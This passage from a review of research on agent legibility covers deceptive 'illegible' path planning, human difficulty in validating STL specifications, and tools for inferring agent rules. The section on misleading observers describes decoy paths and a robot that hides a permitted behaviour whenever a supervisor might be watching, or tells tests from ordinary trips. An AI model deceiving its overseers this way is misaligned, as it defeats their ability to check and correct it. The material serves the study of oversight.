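An agent can make its rules easier to see without travelling further when several routes are equally short and one shows the rules more clearly. Otherwise, it has to take a longer route, for instance to cross a colour just to show that the colour is allowed. For a delivery robot that makes the same trip a hundred times a day, it would make more sense to take the longer route once, as a demonstration, than on every trip.

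Planning a legible path also takes more computing. Faria and colleagues compared their method, PoL-MDP, with an earlier one that tracks what the observer believes after every move. On most of their larger mazes, the earlier method failed to finish within two hours in 40–60% of tests. PoL-MDP is faster because it ignores the history of the path. It always finished, and its paths were about as legible as the earlier method's when the number of possible goals varied.

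Rani and colleagues found that their planner needed less than 0.05 seconds for optimal behaviour or commitment, even on the largest grids. Avoidance took between 0.14 and 24.4 seconds. The slowest case was a 6×6 grid, while a 10×10 grid of the same type took under a quarter of a second, so grid size doesn't reliably predict difficulty. A planner for rule sets would also have to work out how an agent would behave under every candidate set, and each extra colour doubles the number of candidates.

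People may also dislike behaviour that is too clear. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot inferred what its user wanted and helped steer towards it. With ordinary assistance, participants could tell which goal the robot had inferred in 54 of 100 trials. This rose to 96 with moderately legible motion and 99 with highly legible motion. But some participants found the highly legible robot overly assertive and preferred the moderate one.

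### The same mathematics can mislead

A planner that can calculate what an observer will believe can also lead that observer to a false belief. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines illegibility by taking the legibility score and replacing the probability of the true goal with one minus that probability. A path's two scores therefore always add up to 1, and a planner can maximise either.

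They describe two ways to produce an illegible path. With a decoy path, the planner maximises the probability that the observer assigns to a false goal, so the robot sets off towards that goal and turns late. With an ambiguous path, the planner keeps the possible goals about equally probable to the observer. If the observer can see only part of the map, the robot can also stay out of sight. In one of their examples, a direct path had a legibility score of 0.44 for a hostile observer, and a decoy path lowered this to 0.27. When the goals lay in opposite directions, a decoy path lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.23, and for several steps the observer was almost certain of the wrong goal.

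The method can also plan for friendly and hostile observers at once, choosing a path that is clear where friendly observers are watching and misleading where hostile ones are. This works less well when both see the same area. In one such case, the score for the friendly observer fell from 0.43 on the direct path to 0.39. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier research on planning for both kinds of observer.

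Yammanuru and colleagues used only simulated observers, not people. Human viewers might be easier to fool because they look less closely, or harder to fool because a strange path makes them suspicious. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that an observer who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

A planner could use the same trick with rules, choosing the path that makes a false rule set seem most probable. A robot that is allowed to enter blue could avoid it on every map where a supervisor might be watching, much as the programs Leike and colleagues tested avoided the yellow tile only under supervision.

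Sometimes the robot could mislead an observer without taking a longer route. In the earlier teaching example, an observer who believed that the three-colour robot was teaching took its ordinary six-move route as evidence that blue was forbidden. A robot that may enter blue but is built to hide this can take the same route and leave her just as convinced. A supervisor can partly protect herself by choosing test maps where blue lies in the robot's way, but this helps only if the robot can't tell a test from an ordinary trip.

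## Do people judge an agent better when they can read its rules?

A supervisor who can't work out a robot's rules by watching it could ask its designer to write them down. She would then know whether blue is forbidden, even if the robot rarely goes near it. But she usually also wants to know what the robot will do. To predict that from the rules, she has to consider all the paths they permit, whereas inferring the rules from a path means considering all the rule sets that fit it.

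### Rules written in signal temporal logic

Engineers often write an agent's rules as a formal specification, in a mathematical language that gives every statement one exact meaning. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language of this kind for describing how quantities such as position or speed must behave over time. The operator G ("globally") marks a condition that must hold throughout a period, and F ("finally") marks one that must hold at least once during it. A specification for the three-colour robot might be

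G[0,10] (distance to orange > 0) ∧ F[0,10] (distance to goal < 1)

In plain words: "From step 0 to step 10, never be on orange, and at some point during those steps, be at the goal."

The formula is fairly easy to read but harder to check. Suppose the supervisor also wants the robot to keep off blue. The shortest routes that the formula permits take six moves and cross purple, so if she imagines only those, she will approve the formula. But it also permits an eight-move route across blue. To notice the problem, she has to look for a path that the formula permits but she doesn't want.

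Validation means checking whether a specification will always produce what its user wants. A computer can do this if someone has written down exactly what the user wants, but people often can't be that precise.

Many researchers have assumed that people can validate formal specifications by reading them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications human-interpretable. Three cited relevant social science research, and none of the 25 tested the claim on people.

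### Will this robot always win?

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal specifications. Participants saw a gridworld game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants judged whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases each and earned money for correct answers.

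Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random, but worse than calling every specification valid without reading it. That would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid.

Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as English text with each condition on its own line, and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly with the format, the length of the specification, or how deeply its conditions were nested. All the specifications were short, however. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were equivalent to a paragraph at most, far shorter than those in any real system.

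People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied considerably even among those who knew the subject well. Education predicted accuracy when the analysis included other factors, but on its own it did not correlate significantly with the score (p = 0.079).

Participants also approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, like a supervisor who imagines only the six-move routes. The bias resembles the default assumption in *Assessing Policy Updates* that feedback improves an agent. It is dangerous in a supervisor because the specifications she wrongly approves let the robot fail.

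People were slightly more confident when their judgements were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

### Drawing paths before answering

If people approve specifications because they consider too few paths, making them look for more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* using active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material instead of just reading it. Fifty-five adults completed the experiment, which used a simpler game. The blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

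Two groups had to draw paths before they answered. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three paths that met it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one path that met it and lost. In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
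| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing paths nearly doubled the time people spent and did not significantly improve the match between their confidence and their accuracy. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Even so, 67% accuracy would be too low for most uses. Scores were higher than in 2023, but that doesn't show that people had become better at the task, because this experiment used a different game and offered two answers instead of three.

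Drawing paths may have helped so little because people could draw three winning paths and still miss a losing one that would prove the specification invalid. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that met it. They apparently understood the rules well enough to follow them, but didn't find a losing path. Others had trouble with the rules themselves. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to meet.

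One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would allow it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program find them. STL suits the second idea because it can measure how narrowly a path meets a condition. A path that stays five cells away from orange meets "distance to orange > 0" by a wider margin than one that passes right beside it, so a program could show people the permitted paths that come closest to breaking a rule.

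Even after both experiments, *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls STL intuitive. It also says that people must closely supervise language models that translate requirements into STL. This supervision is a safeguard only if the people can tell when a formula is wrong.

### Stated rewards and demonstrations

These specifications were all hard rules. For soft rules, researchers can tell people the agent's rewards, and several experiments have tested how best to do this. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah found that stating the rewards directly worked well however many features the reward function had, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Explanations that grouped related features worked better than anything except stating the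 rewards directly, and reduced the workload when there were many features. Sanneman also varied the number of agents and how many tasks people had to do at once, and concluded from the experiments as a whole that complete information requires more mental work.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a program to form the groups. Suppose a robot loses 3 points for crossing orange and 2.9 for crossing blue. "It loses about 3 points for crossing either colour" is simpler than listing both numbers and almost as accurate. If the robot lost only 1 point for crossing blue, the same summary would lead people to expect detours around blue that the robot wouldn't make. In both tasks, workload was related to how much detail an explanation kept, and people's knowledge of the features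 was related to how accurately the explanation gave the rewards. In a grid-navigation task, accuracy was also related to how well people knew the agent's behaviour. This wasn't so in a task about collecting coloured samples, where the explanations were harder to take in visually.

These results help in choosing among written explanations, but don't show whether reading is better than watching. *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a pilot study. Twelve people worked with a robot to clear toy ducks and Lego pieces from a simulated table. Nine first watched demonstrations of a robot and a human doing this well, at one of three levels of difficulty. The other three could consult a score sheet as they played, which listed the reward for each object and each partner.

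The people with the score sheet were the worst at picking the team's strategy from a list, and the people who had watched easy demonstrations were the best. This is plausible because the sheet listed the rewards but not the strategy, so its readers had to work out who should pick up what. But each group had only three people, so one confused participant could have produced the result.

People can do much better by reading than by watching when the written information directly answers the question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave demonstrations to correct a robot arm whose reward function was wrong about one feature. Some first watched the robot act, and they often misidentified the feature. Others got an explanation that named the feature, and only their demonstrations improved the reward function on average. The experiment detected no difference in workload.

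The two kinds of information may also work best together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the game the agent was focusing on, some saw which rewards it expected, and some saw both. Only those who saw both did significantly better than a control group. Lee (2024) ran experiments in several gridworlds and concluded, in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, that the best way to teach people about an agent probably depends on the task.

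### Asking to see a particular behaviour

People can also ask to see particular behaviour, an approach that falls between reading an agent's rules and watching whatever it happens to do. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets them do this for a car on a simulated four-lane highway. The user chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, she can ask for clips in which the car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system translates her choices into a formula in a temporal logic related to STL and searches a library of recordings for clips that match.

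In their first study, 40 people recruited online had about ten minutes of training and then matched queries to clips or written descriptions. Each of the six questions had four possible answers. People did better than chance on all six and answered four of them correctly about 90% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from misunderstanding, and often ignoring, the condition on the middle of the clip. So people with no background in logic can use statements about time if they can build them from menus. But these participants only had to recognise what a query described, without considering everything it permits.

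The second study was closer to rule inference. Thirteen graduate students had to find out what triggered a change in the car's behaviour. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash into others. All the students saw two clips of the change and suggested triggers. Eight of them then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT. The other five watched clips from HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks out moments it rates as important.

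Students who used ASQ-IT could look for evidence against their own ideas. One suspected that the trigger was being above another car, perhaps only in lane 2, so they planned to ask for clips where the car was above another one in a different lane. A supervisor who puts a blue cell in the robot's way tests an idea in the same way. A student in the HIGHLIGHTS group complained that even a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they couldn't refute anything.

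On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. In the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users named the exact trigger, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56 on Fisher's exact test). The ASQ-IT users also had more room to improve, because two of the eight had included the right trigger among their first ideas, compared with four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The study shows how people use such a tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool leads to more correct answers.

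ASQ-IT can also only find behaviour that appears in its recordings. If none of them shows the three-colour robot with blue on its direct route, the supervisor still has to run the robot on a new map.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program, rather than a person, learns a rule about time from a teacher who labels example paths and answers questions in plain language. The researchers have not yet tried this method with human users.

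### What a fair comparison would need

One possible defence of written rules is that the capture-the-flag experiments required participants to do much more than read. They had to combine several conditions, consider every path these allowed, and check both that the agent stayed safe and that it finished its task. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which students and researchers, all with some training in a similar logic, judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, although they had only two answers to choose from. They still had more trouble when the sequence didn't satisfy the formula.

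The reply is good, so the 45% and 65% can't be compared with the scores of people who watched paths. Those people never had to say whether an agent would always be safe, which no number of safe trips can prove.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to use the same robots and maps for everyone. One group would read the rules in plain English, a second would watch paths for the same amount of time, and a third would do both, as Siu and colleagues recommend. Everyone should then predict the robot's path on new maps and say whether it could ever enter certain cells, because readers asked to name the rules could just copy them. The robot should be able to enter half of these cells, so that people who always answer "no" don't seem to understand it.

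The researchers would also need to distinguish between questions that watchers can answer from the paths and questions that they can't. If a reader does better on blue than someone who watched the six-move path, that shows she had more information, not that she reasoned better. The researchers should vary the number and kind of rules too. Three prohibitions on colours are easy to read, but with twenty rules full of exceptions, a watcher might do better than a reader, at least at predicting what the robot does on an ordinary trip.

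Finally, the comparison should include some robots that don't follow their written rules. In the capture-the-flag experiments, the agent always obeyed its specification, but a real robot may have learned something different from what its designer wrote. Someone who only reads "never enter orange" can't discover that the robot sometimes enters orange.
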